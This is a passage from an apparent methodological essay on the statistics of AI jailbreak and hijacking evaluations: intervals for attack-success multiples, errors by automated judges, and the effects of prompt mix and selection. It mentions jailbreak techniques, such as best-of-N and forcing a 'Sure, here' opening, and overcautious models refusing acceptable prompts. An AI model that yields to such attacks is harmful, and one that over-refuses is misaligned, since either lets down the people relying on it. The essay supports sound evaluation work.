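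For small tests, this is a weak case against the Bayesian method. Its average coverage was 97.4%, and it wrongly found a difference between equally good models 2.3% of the time, under the permitted 5%. It also detected real differences more often than the alternative, in 24% of cases against 20%. The criticism is more serious for larger tests. The method draws 10,000 random guesses at the models' true rates and weights them by how well they fit the data. As the data grow, fewer guesses fit, so the result depends on a handful of them. This is a likely cause of the problem, and drawing more guesses or choosing them better might fix it.

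Both papers compare models by the difference between their rates, and Bowyer and colleagues also use odds ratios. Neither paper's simulations test intervals for the risk ratio, which is the figure usually given in press releases. The findings still apply to each of the two rates in that ratio.

### Related prompts and repeated runs

All the intervals so far assume that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence. Many safety tests break this assumption by rewording each request in several ways or sending it several times. If a model refuses a request for malware in one wording, it will probably refuse it in another, so the second refusal adds little information.

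*The Great Pretender* reports Wilson intervals for 1,000 prompts, each run five times with different random seeds, and uses 5,000 as the sample size. At an attack success rate of 1%, the interval would be 0.76% to 1.32%. With a sample size of 1,000, it would be 0.54% to 1.83%, more than twice as wide. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination*, which ran each exam question three times, more cautiously averages the correct answers over the three runs and uses the number of questions as the sample size.

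Running 1,000 prompts five times each usually gives as much information as somewhere between 1,000 independent results, if runs of the same prompt are perfectly correlated, and 5,000, if they are uncorrelated. If *S* runs of the same prompt have a correlation of *ρ*, then *N* results contain about as much information as *N*/(1 + (*S* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Arawjo measured a median correlation of about 0.75 on ordinary benchmarks run five times on each of several models. At that correlation, the 5,000 results would be equivalent to 1,250 independent ones. Jailbreak tests may have a different correlation, which testers can estimate from their own runs.

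Anthropic's computer-use hijacking test shows how counting attempts rather than scenarios can mislead. Attacks succeeded about 13 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5. If the 2,800 attempts per model were all independent, the confidence interval for that ratio would be roughly 8 to 22. But all 15 successes against Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 7 times as many scenarios against Opus 4.8, and the interval for that ratio is about 1 to 50. This wider interval better reflects how little a test with 14 scenarios can establish about other scenarios.

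Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions that come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. In small samples, a Bayesian model that allowed for differences between the groups gave intervals with the right coverage. The textbook interval and a common correction for grouping did not.

When two models receive the same prompts, an unpaired analysis usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference between their attack success rates. Models tend to fail on the same difficult prompts, and a paired analysis can remove that shared variation. *Breaking the Assumptions* uses unpaired tests and treats its prompts as independent. This probably overstates the uncertainty in its comparisons if the prompts were unrelated to one another, but could understate it if many were variants of the same request.

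### When the ranking holds anyway

Defenders of multiples can reply that buyers often need to know only which model is safer. An interval of 1.4 to 84 is informative for that purpose because it excludes 1. If the two models were equally likely to fail, 12 failures would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 1 in only about one test in 200.

Changed verdicts also affect the ranking less than the multiple. The table shows the intervals when model A fails on 11 of 100 prompts and the reference model fails on one to four.

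| Reference model's failures | Multiple | 95% interval | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1.4 to 84 | 3.5 to 17.7 points |
| 2 | 5.5 | 1.3 to 24 | 2.1 to 16.8 points |
| 3 | 3.7 | 1.1 to 13 | 0.8 to 15.9 points |
| 4 | 2.75 | 0.9 to 8.3 | −0.5 to 15.0 points |

Suppose a tester finds 11 failures by model A and 1 by the reference model. Two more failures by the reference model would cut the multiple by two thirds, but the interval would still exclude 1. The ranking would become uncertain only if the reference model had three more failures. As long as the prompts are independent, the tester could therefore reasonably report that model A is less safe, but saying it is "11 times more likely" to fail is a much stronger claim.

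The condition about independence matters here because the lower limit of 1.4 is already close to 1. If the 100 prompts were really 20 requests in five wordings each, a correlation of just 0.1 between results for different wordings of the same request would widen the interval until its lower limit reached 1. Cisco's comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with o1-preview is less sensitive to this condition. Even if its 50 prompts contained only as much information as 10 independent ones, the lower limit for the ratio would be about 1.35.

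## How judge errors distort the multiple

A larger prompt set narrows the confidence interval around a multiple, but if the judge miscounts the failures, the interval narrows around the wrong number.

The size of the error follows from two rates. If a model's true failure rate is *a*, harmful responses make up a share *a* of the total and harmless ones a share 1 − *a*. The judge flags the first group at its true-positive rate (TPR) and the second at its false-positive rate (FPR), so

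measured rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *a*.

A model that never fails has a measured attack success rate equal to the judge's false positive rate (FPR). Each percentage point of true failure adds only TPR − FPR points to the measured rate, where TPR is the judge's true positive rate.

### False alarms shrink large multiples

Suppose two models fail on 0.5% and 5.5% of requests, a true multiple of 11. They are graded by a judge that most testers would consider very good: it catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The safer model's measured rate is 2.4%, made up of 0.45 percentage points of real failures and 1.99 points of false alarms. The other model's is 6.8%, made up of 4.95 points of real failures and 1.89 points of false alarms, so the measured multiple is only 2.8.

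Judge errors distort the difference much less than the multiple. The FPR cancels when we subtract one rate from the other, so the measured difference is the true difference of 5 points multiplied by TPR − FPR, here 0.88, which gives 4.4 points. The table uses the same judge for four pairs of models, all with a true multiple of 11.

| True rates | Measured rates | Measured multiple | True difference | Measured difference |
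|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 55% | 6.4% and 50.4% | 7.9 | 50 points | 44 points |
| 1% and 11% | 2.9% and 11.7% | 4.1 | 10 points | 8.8 points |
| 0.5% and 5.5% | 2.4% and 6.8% | 2.8 | 5 points | 4.4 points |
| 0.05% and 0.55% | 2.0% and 2.5% | 1.2 | 0.5 points | 0.44 points |

As the models get safer, false alarms make up a larger share of each measured rate, and the multiple gets closer to 1. If the judge had raised no false alarms and had missed the same share of harmful responses for both models, the multiple would have stayed at 11 in every row.

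We can also run the calculation backwards. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, then

true multiple = (measured rate of A − FPR) / (measured rate of B − FPR).

If a judge has the same error rates on both models, the share of harmful responses it catches cancels out of the ratio, and only its false alarms distort the multiple. Enkrypt AI reported a multiple of 11 (45% against about 4%) using an undisclosed judge. If that judge wrongly flagged 2% of each model's harmless responses, the true multiple would be about 21, and at 3% it would be about 39. Shared false alarms therefore make a published multiple too small, whereas sceptics usually suspect it is too large.

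### When the judge errs more on one model

When a judge's error rates differ between two models, the measured failure rates can differ even if the true rates are equal. Suppose two models both fail on 0.5% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful responses from each. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the first model's harmless responses and 2% of the second's, the measured rates are 0.55% and 2.4%, so the second model appears to fail 4.4 times as often. This happens even though the judge classifies about 98% of the second model's responses correctly, and more than 99% of the first's. Unequal errors can also reverse the ranking. If the first model's true rate were 1%, it would fail twice as often as the second, but its measured rate would still be less than half the second's.

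Judge errors can distort the multiple even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. The judge misses more harm on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second, but the total number of errors is about the same for each.

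They also cite a research team that found Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely, which both of the team's judges, one based on rules and one on GPT-4, often mistook for harm. The team rarely saw these false alarms with other models. Other researchers they cite found that attack success rates varied with response length, which may partly reflect judges making different errors on long and short text.

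The writing style of a response affects how often judges misclassify it. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 model responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports and stories. Human annotators who saw only the rewritten versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had preserved the harm. Four safety judges then scored the responses. The table shows the share of harmful responses each judge missed and the share of harmless ones it flagged.

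| Judge | Missed, original | Missed, as a story | False alarms, original | False alarms, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Each percentage is based on 50 responses, so the largest change, 24 points, comes from 12 of them. Bullet points improved every judge's accuracy only slightly.

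Suppose two models both fail on 5% of requests, but one answers in the original styles and the other tells stories. With the HarmBench classifier's error rates, their measured failure rates would be about 25% and 17%, a multiple of 1.5 due entirely to style. Enkrypt AI's testers hid their harmful requests inside stories, so style could have affected their results too, depending on the judge and how each model answered.

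### How often judges are wrong

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 responses from many models and attacks. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to detect harmful responses. The other three were small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. The classifier found 97% of the harmful responses, but only 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Few of the responses flagged by the prompted models were harmless, but these models missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful ones.

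Gao doesn't report false-positive rates, but they can be calculated from the published precision, true-positive rate and accuracy. Those figures imply that about 270 of the responses were harmful and 326 harmless. The classifier must have missed 7 of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 52 of the harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 16%. The last three columns of the table below apply each judge's error rates to two hypothetical models that truly fail on 1% and 11% of requests.

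| Judge | TPR | FPR | Share of the 596 flagged | Measured rate, 1% model | Measured rate, 11% model | Measured multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% | 16.8% | 24.9% | 1.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% | 13.1% | 18.3% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 0.9% | 8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 0.6% | 3% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.8 |

Human annotators considered 45% of the 596 responses harmful. Depending on the judge, the measured rate for those same responses ranged from 3% to 53%. Comparing the lowest rate with the highest would suggest a 17-fold difference in attack success, even though the responses were identical.

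The judge that misses five harmful responses in six preserves the multiple best, because it raises so few false alarms. Its FPR comes from only three mistakes, though, so the 2.5 is rough. Gao recommends trained classifiers over prompted models. That is sound advice for estimating a rate near 50%, but in a ratio between two fairly safe models, the classifier's 16% FPR distorts the result more than the other judge's poor detection does. Better prompts might have helped the general-purpose models, which Gao didn't tune.

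The 16.8% shows a risk but is not a prediction, because a judge's FPR depends on which harmless responses it grades. Responses that start to comply and then wander off topic are much harder to recognise as harmless than flat refusals, and a set of responses to jailbreaks probably contains many of them. A very safe model that mostly refuses outright should produce fewer false positives.

The judge in MLCommons' draft jailbreak benchmark had a false-positive rate of 29.7%, probably because it was tested on a sample with many borderline cases. Across 39 models, it flagged only 20.1% of all responses to ordinary harmful prompts. If it had wrongly flagged 29.7% of the harmless responses and caught an even larger share of the harmful ones, it would have flagged at least 29.7% overall.

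Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report the worst judge performance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and collected human labels for 6,642 responses. Four judges then scored a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unaltered requests and 58% of the time on a larger Gemma model's. Changing the threshold for flagging a response wouldn't have helped much. One judge scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

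That doesn't mean judges do no better than chance in ordinary tests. To save effort, they collected labels only for responses that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. Every harmless response in the data was therefore one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged, and the easy refusals were missing. The data also left out any harmful responses that StrongREJECT had missed, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all harmful responses a judge would catch. The same HarmBench classifier was right 90% of the time in Gao's test and 83% in the one by Eiras and colleagues.

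Most of the flags were wrong. Human labellers considered 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, as 78% harmful, but its counts and its description of the ratings both support the lower figure.) The labellers also defined harm broadly, asking whether the model was trying to comply, so malware that wouldn't run still counted.

False alarms inflate the attack success rate more when an attack makes many attempts per request. The best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts and counts as successful if the judge flags any response. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, independently each time, then a model that never gives a harmful response will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest once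 Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms.

A panel of judges doesn't correct errors that its members share. On several requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

Newer models aren't always better judges. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 model configurations on conversations between people and AI companions, and their false-positive rates ranged from 3% to 90%. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 26% of harmless conversations and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 23%, while a much smaller Qwen model flagged 3%. Such conversations are often ambiguous, so these rates may not carry over to jailbreak tests. *UDHRBench* (2026), which concerns human rights, found that three of its judges made the opposite error of missing violations. One of them, Fanar, missed at least 14 violations for every false alarm, and about five after the testers added examples to its instructions.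 Another judge's safety filter often stopped it from scoring responses that really were violations. If a tester dropped those responses, the count would leave out real failures.

### Multiplying by precision

Gao and Schwinn et al. both suggest multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision. If the judge flagged 20% of responses as harmful and was right about 80% of those, the corrected rate would be 16%. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful responses the judge missed, so it works best when the judge misses few.

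Precision, however, depends on how often the model fails:

precision = TPR × *a* / (TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)).

Gao's classifier had a precision of 83.5% on a set of responses, 45% of which were harmful. With the same error rates, its precision would be 43% for a model that fails on 11% of requests and 6% for one that fails on 1%. Multiplying the safer model's measured rate of 16.8% by 83.5% would lower it to 14%, which is still 14 times the true rate.

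Multiplying both models' attack success rates by the same precision would leave the ratio at 1.5, because the precision cancels out. Using each model's own precision would return the ratio to 11.

Testers can do this by having people check every flagged response. If each model in the 0.5% and 5.5% example received 1,000 requests, the judge would flag about 93 responses in all, and reviewers could expect to confirm about 4 or 5 from the safer model and 50 from the other. Cisco similarly had people verify the jailbreaks in its test of DeepSeek-R1. The safer model would have so few confirmed failures that the confidence interval would still be wide.

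### Solving for the true rate

We can also solve the judge-error equation for *a*:

*a* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. People label a separate set of responses, the tester uses them to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR, and the formula uses those rates to correct the measured attack success rate. Unlike precision, the two rates needn't change when the model fails more or less often, so the labelled set can contain a much larger share of harmful responses than the test.

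In the earlier example, the formula turns 2.44% and 6.84% back into 0.5% and 5.5%. But that assumes the tester knows the FPR exactly and that chance doesn't affect the count. If the judge happened to flag 18 of the safer model's 1,000 responses instead of 24, the corrected rate would be (1.8 − 2) / 0.88, or −0.2%. About 16% of such tests would give a negative estimate. Setting that estimate to zero, as Lee and colleagues do with the ends of their confidence intervals, gives a possible rate but makes the multiple undefined.

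Uncertainty about the FPR is worse. Suppose the judge flags four of 200 harmless responses. The tester would estimate an FPR of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 5%. If the FPR were 0.8%, the true multiple would be 3.7; at 2% it would be 11, and at 2.4% it would be over 100. Above 2.44%, the safer model's corrected failure rate would be negative. To estimate the FPR to within 0.2 percentage points, the tester would need labels for about 19,000 harmless responses, and even then the multiple could be from 8 to 19.

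Lee and colleagues use labels more efficiently by starting with a small pilot set and then deciding how many harmless and harmful responses to label. For this judge and the safer model, their rule gives about 18 harmless responses for every harmful one, because false alarms are the main source of error.

Having people score a random sample is sometimes better than using a judge. For a model that fails 0.5% of the time, even with unlimited judged responses and a judge as good as the one in the example, the corrected estimate has about five times the variance of a simple human count that uses the same number of random labels. The judge compares better at rates nearer 50%, where scoring many responses helps more. It is therefore least useful for the safest models, which are usually the ones in the denominator.

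Some newer methods avoid parts of the problem. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's errors together, and constrains the errors to a plausible range. This reduces the variance when labels are scarce but adds a small bias. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) is for testers who only need to know if a rate is below some limit. It adjusts the limit for the judge's errors instead of adjusting the result. With the judge from the example, a 1% limit on true failures becomes a 2.88% limit on flagged responses. Neither method gives a precise multiple when the data contain few real failures.

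### Prediction-powered inference

A third correction, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't require separate estimates of the TPR and FPR. The judge scores every response, and people label a random sample. The tester works out how much the judge overcounts in the sample and subtracts that from the judge's overall rate. Suppose the judge flags 244 of 10,000 responses, or 2.44%. In a random sample of 500, it flags 12, and people find 3 harmful. The judge overcounts by 9 in 500, or 1.8 points, so the corrected rate is 0.64%.

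In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues object that PPI becomes biased if the share of harmful responses differs between the labelled sample and the rest. For example, if half the labelled responses had been harmful, the judge would have undercounted harm in that sample by 4 percentage points, and PPI would have wrongly raised the safer model's rate from 2.4% to 6.4%. Testers can avoid this by drawing the labelled sample at random from the responses of the model they are testing, but they then need new labels for every model.

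Even with a proper random sample, the estimate of 0.64% has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so the true value could be zero. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is unreliable and uses only the human labels if the judge adds no information. Arawjo, who built these corrections into evalstats, measures a judge's usefulness by *ρ*², the squared correlation between its scores and human scores. Arawjo advises aiming for at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using.

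For yes-or-no verdicts, *ρ*² follows from the error rates and falls sharply as failures become rare. The judge in the example has a *ρ*² of 0.78 on a model that fails half the time, 0.63 on one that fails 5.5% of the time, and 0.16 on one that fails 0.5% of the time. In the last case, 500 human labels plus 10,000 judge verdicts give about as much information as 590 human labels alone.

Arawjo recommends labelling at least 30 responses per condition. That may be enough for essay scores, but 30 random responses from the safer model would include no harmful ones 86% of the time. More than half the time, the judge and the human labels would agree on all 30, and PPI would leave the measured rate unchanged. Arawjo warns that the software treats the judge as error-free when agreement is perfect, and suggests adding two made-up disagreements, one in each direction.

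Many researchers check that a judge agrees well with people and then analyse its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo's simulations show that this is risky. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. With yes-or-no scores and a kappa of 0.81, conventionally called "almost perfect", statistical tests still found a difference between equal groups about 37% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. Kappa summarises agreement over all the items, so it can be high even when the judge slightly favours one group. With a large number of scores, that slight bias can produce a statistically significant difference.

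Arawjo also demonstrates this with real essays. Six language models graded 860 essays on four topics, and their averaged scores had a kappa of 0.66 with human ratings on a sample of 30 essays per topic. A test on the models' scores showed a significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002). The full set of human scores, which the imagined researcher didn't have, showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). PPI, using the same sample, gave *p* = 0.31. When Arawjo redrew the sample 300 times, the PPI test found a difference in 5% of the draws, as it should.

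### When a shared judge's errors cancel

Testers often reply that they used the same judge for every model, so its errors should cancel. This is nearly true for the difference between two models' attack success rates. If the judge is better than chance and has the same TPR and FPR for both models, the measured difference has the right sign but is too small by a known factor.

For a multiple, equal error rates aren't enough. Dividing the measured rate by the true one gives the number of flags per truly harmful response:

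measured rate / *a* = TPR + FPR × (1 − *a*) / *a*.

The measured multiple is correct only when the judge raises the same number of flags per harmful response for both models, counting false alarms. If the judge has the same true and false positive rates on both models, this happens only when it raises no false alarms or the models are equally safe. In the example with true attack success rates of 0.5% and 5.5%, the judge raises 4.9 flags per harmful response for the safer model and 1.2 for the other, so the multiple falls from 11 to 2.8.

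Unequal error rates can bring the measured multiple closer to the true one. If the safer model usually refuses outright, the judge might wrongly flag only 0.2% of its harmless responses, compared with 2% of the other model's. The measured multiple would then be 10.5. A tester who corrected it by assuming equal error rates would make it less accurate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used questions with known answers to test the idea that judge errors cancel. Two language models judged the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to exam questions in mathematics and biology. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's. The last column shows this difference after a Rogan–Gladen correction that uses one set of error rates for both models.

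| Subject | Judge | True difference | According to the judge | After the shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.3 points | −4.6 points | −8.9 points |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 points | −3.8 points | −5.7 points |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 4.8 points | −12.7 points | −33.0 points |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 4.8 points | −11.5 points | −21.8 points |

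Both judges put the wrong model ahead in biology, with confidence intervals that excluded zero, and the shared correction made the error larger. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so a small value magnifies any difference in the judge's error rates between the models. In biology, TPR − FPR was 0.09 to 0.18 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 to 0.53 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident wrong answer but gave intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++ with separate labels got the direction right but put the gap at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

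These judges marked exam answers, and marked biology badly, so we can't infer much about jailbreak tests from the size of their errors. The mathematics results are more worrying because the judges were moderately good at marking those answers. Their performance differed so little between the two models that the gap could be due to chance, yet they still reported a difference between the models that barely existed. Fiedler recommends measuring TPR − FPR separately for each model before trusting any correction that assumes it is the same.

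A large enough gap can remain even when the judge's error rates differ between the two sides. CAISI's jailbreak rates, 94% for R1-0528 and 8% for the American models, are an example. Suppose we know only that the judge flagged at most 30% of each side's harmless responses and caught at least half of its harmful ones. R1-0528's true rate would then be at least 91% and the American models' at most 16%, so the true multiple would be at least 5.7. It would have no upper limit, because the whole 8% could be false alarms.

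## How the choice of prompts and comparison models changes the multiple

Even with a perfect judge, the multiple would depend on which requests the tester sent. Suppose one model fails on 1% of malware requests and 40% of requests for sexual content, and a weaker model fails on 10% and 60%. The weaker model is ten times as likely to fail on a malware request but only 1.5 times as likely to fail on a request for sexual content. The table shows the multiple a tester would report for different mixes of the two.

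| Malware requests | Sexual content requests | Safer model | Weaker model | Multiple | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1% | 10% | 10 | 9 points |
| 90% | 10% | 4.9% | 15% | 3.1 | 10.1 points |
| 50% | 50% | 20.5% | 35% | 1.7 | 14.5 points |
| 10% | 90% | 36.1% | 55% | 1.5 | 18.9 points |

The models are the same in every row. Swapping a tenth of the malware requests for requests of the other kind is enough to cut the multiple from 10 to 3.1. To see why, let *w*<sub>*i*</sub> be the share of prompts in category *i*, and let the weaker and safer models fail on that category at rates *p*<sub>*i*</sub> and *q*<sub>*i*</sub>. Then

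multiple = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*p*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*q*<sub>*i*</sub>.

The overall multiple is an average of the category multiples *p*<sub>*i*</sub>/*q*<sub>*i*</sub>, weighted by each category's share of the safer model's failures rather than its share of the prompts. In the 90/10 mix, requests for sexual content make up 10% of the prompts but 82% of the safer model's failures, so their multiple of 1.5 gets most of the weight. The difference between the models' attack success rates also depends on the mix, but here it only doubles.

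The multiple also changes with the type of prompt for current models. In Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 4 Neon's attack success rate is 4.1 times GPT-6.2 Astra's for help with chemical weapons (5.7% against 1.4%), 2.1 times for biological weapons and 10 times for cheating.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), a benchmark based on government regulations, allows a finer comparison. A language model scored each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. Subtracting the average score from 1 gives a failure rate that counts a partial or evasive answer as half a failure. The table converts some of the scores for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3 into failure rates.

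| Category | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.3 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrating suffering | 3% | 66% | 22 |
| Weapons | 2% | 24% | 12 |
| Adult content | 14% | 70% | 5 |
| Automated decision-making | 79% | 86% | 1.1 |
| Violent acts | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Fraud | 0% | 18% | undefined |
| All prompts | 11% | 28% | 2.5 |

The category multiples are rough, because a category has only about 60 prompts on average. The ranking is more reliable, because Claude Haiku 4.5 scored at least as well as Grok 4.3 in all 43 categories. Changing the categories' weights therefore couldn't put Grok 4.3 ahead, but it could make the multiple anything from 1 upwards.

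### Ratio of averages or average of ratios

A tester with results for several categories can either average each model's rates and then divide, or divide within each category and then average the ratios. With equal numbers of malware and sexual content requests, the first method gives 35 / 20.5, or 1.7. The second gives (10 + 1.5) / 2, or 5.75.

The ratio of harmful responses on the whole test is 1.7. The 5.75 is an average of the category ratios and doesn't correspond to any particular set of responses. It gives the malware category, where the safer model fails on 1 request in 100, as much weight as the category where it fails on 40 in 100.

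The average of ratios also depends on which model is the reference. If the weaker model were the reference, the category ratios would be 0.1 and 0.67, which average 0.38. By that average, the weaker model is 2.6 times as likely to fail (1/0.38), rather than 5.75 times.

Averaging ratios across categories of prompts can make each of two models look worse than the other, depending on which is the baseline. Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek V3.2 have almost the same overall score on *AIR-BENCH Live*. DeepSeek's failure rate is 5.3 times Llama's for depicting violence, while Llama's is 3.5 times DeepSeek's for deterring people from taking part in democracy. Averaging the two ratios makes DeepSeek look 2.8 times as unsafe as Llama if Llama is the baseline, but makes Llama look 1.9 times as unsafe as DeepSeek if DeepSeek is the baseline. The geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two ratios,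 avoids this contradiction, but it is zero or undefined if either model has no failures in a category.

When there are several reference models, the multiple also depends on whether their rates are averaged before dividing or the separate multiples are averaged afterwards. If a model fails on 60% of requests and two reference models fail on 2% and 10%, the separate multiples are 30 and 6, which average 18. Dividing by the reference models' average rate of 6% gives a multiple of 10. The average of the separate multiples is always at least as large as the multiple based on the average rate. Readers can't interpret CAISI's average multiple of 12 for agent hijacking without knowing which method was used.

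### Prompts that any model may answer

Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 "harmful" prompts that Junjie Chu and colleagues had written to compare jailbreak methods. There were ten prompts for each of 16 categories of activity that AI companies' usage policies restrict. Without any jailbreak, the prompts succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% on Vicuna 7B. In some categories, including adult content, the rate for some models was between 80% and 94%.

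Either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts were not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found many harmless prompts, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another that asked how subscriptions to adult websites work.

They then compared the ten prompts about political activities with OpenAI's policy, which banned campaigning and lobbying. Answering one prompt would clearly break the policy, answering two others clearly would not, and the remaining seven were borderline. The prompt that clearly called for a violation asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it. Many of the others asked only whether the model *could* do something. When asked whether it could write policy proposals for a candidate, for example, Llama 3 just asked for more details. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this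 category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. That conclusion doesn't follow if most of the answers were allowed. But the policy also banned "facilitating" these activities, so a stricter reader could count most of the borderline prompts as violations.

Acceptable prompts pull the multiple towards 1 when both models answer them. If a share *h* of the prompts is acceptable and both models answer all of those, a model that fails at rate *p* on the rest has a measured rate of *h* + (1 − *h*)*p*. Subtracting *h* from both measured rates before dividing gives the true multiple. The table does this for the rates of 31% and 52%.

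| Share of acceptable prompts | Llama 2's rate on the rest | Vicuna's rate on the rest | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31% | 52% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 23% | 47% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 14% | 40% | 2.9 |
| 25% | 8% | 36% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 1.4% | 31% | 22 |

The arithmetic is the same as for a judge's false alarms, but checking the judge's labels would not reveal the problem, because they are correct that the model complied.

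If one model is overcautious, acceptable prompts can raise the multiple instead. Suppose 40 of 100 prompts are acceptable, and one model answers all 40 while the other answers only 20. If both models refuse the remaining 60, the measured rates are 40% and 20%, a multiple of 2, even though neither model gave a harmful response.

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) recommend testing only requests that most, if not all, developers consider harmful. They note that AdvBench, a widely used prompt set, includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some jurisdictions. Developers' differing views of what is harmful might also explain some of the low scores on AIR-BENCH Live. Three of the 14 models refused none of the requests for advice in heavily regulated industries, perhaps because their developers never meant them to refuse such requests.

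### Prompts chosen because they worked

Testers often want difficult prompts, so they keep the ones that have already broken a model. Suppose two models each fail on 100 of 1,000 candidate prompts, and 40 of those prompts break both. If a tester keeps the 100 that broke model A, model A fails on all of them and model B on 40. Model A then appears 2.5 times as likely to fail, although the two models fail equally often on the full set. If the tester had kept the 100 that broke model B, model B would appear 2.5 times as likely to fail.

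The bias depends on how much the models' failures overlap. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) labelled 41,944 prompt-response pairs from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and found 1,535 harmful responses. On each of 159 prompts, exactly one model failed. A test built from those prompts could make almost any of the models look worst, depending on which ones it included.

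Beyer and colleagues found that researchers often test on as few as 40 to 159 prompts from a larger set, and in many cases document the selection poorly or not at all. They concede that small samples require far fewer resources and can be enough to show a large effect. But readers who don't know how the researchers chose the prompts can't tell whether the choice favoured one model.

Testers can also select the attack. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested 12 models on 50 agent-hijacking cases. They used a strengthened attack because the basic one almost never worked on most of the models. That was sensible, since a test that nearly every model passes cannot rank them. The strengthened attack succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick in 42% of cases, which they described as 21 times the rate for the next model, Grok 4.20.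 But Grok's 2% was a single failure and the other ten models had none, so the multiple depends on one case in a setting that the researchers chose for its high success rates.

Some attacks work better on one model than on another. Many of the attacks that Beyer and colleagues discuss search for wording that makes a model begin its answer with a fixed phrase, usually some version of "Sure, here". A model that normally agrees using different words is harder to attack this way, so it looks safer than it is. Training against one kind of attack can also make a model look safer than it is. R2D2, a model that learned to resist one such attack in training, held up fairly well against similar attacks but remained vulnerable to one in which a second language model rewrites the request.

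A tester who develops an attack on one model and reuses it on another is therefore comparing how well the first resists an attack tailored to it with how well the second resists a borrowed one. CAISI notes that real attackers tailor their techniques to particular targets. Testers come closest to imitating this when they put the same effort into tuning the attack to each model. Using an attack developed on none of the models takes less work and also treats them alike, but it is weaker evidence of how they would withstand a determined attacker.

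### How much results change between prompt sets

Models can also learn to refuse public prompts. Beyer and colleagues warn that a model trained on prompts like those in the test will look more robust than it is. AIR-BENCH Live partly checks for this by running the same models, with the same judge, on public prompts from 2024 and on newly written ones. The table uses the English prompts and again treats one minus the safety score as a failure rate.

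| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts | Multiple against Claude Haiku 4.5, 2024 | Multiple, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
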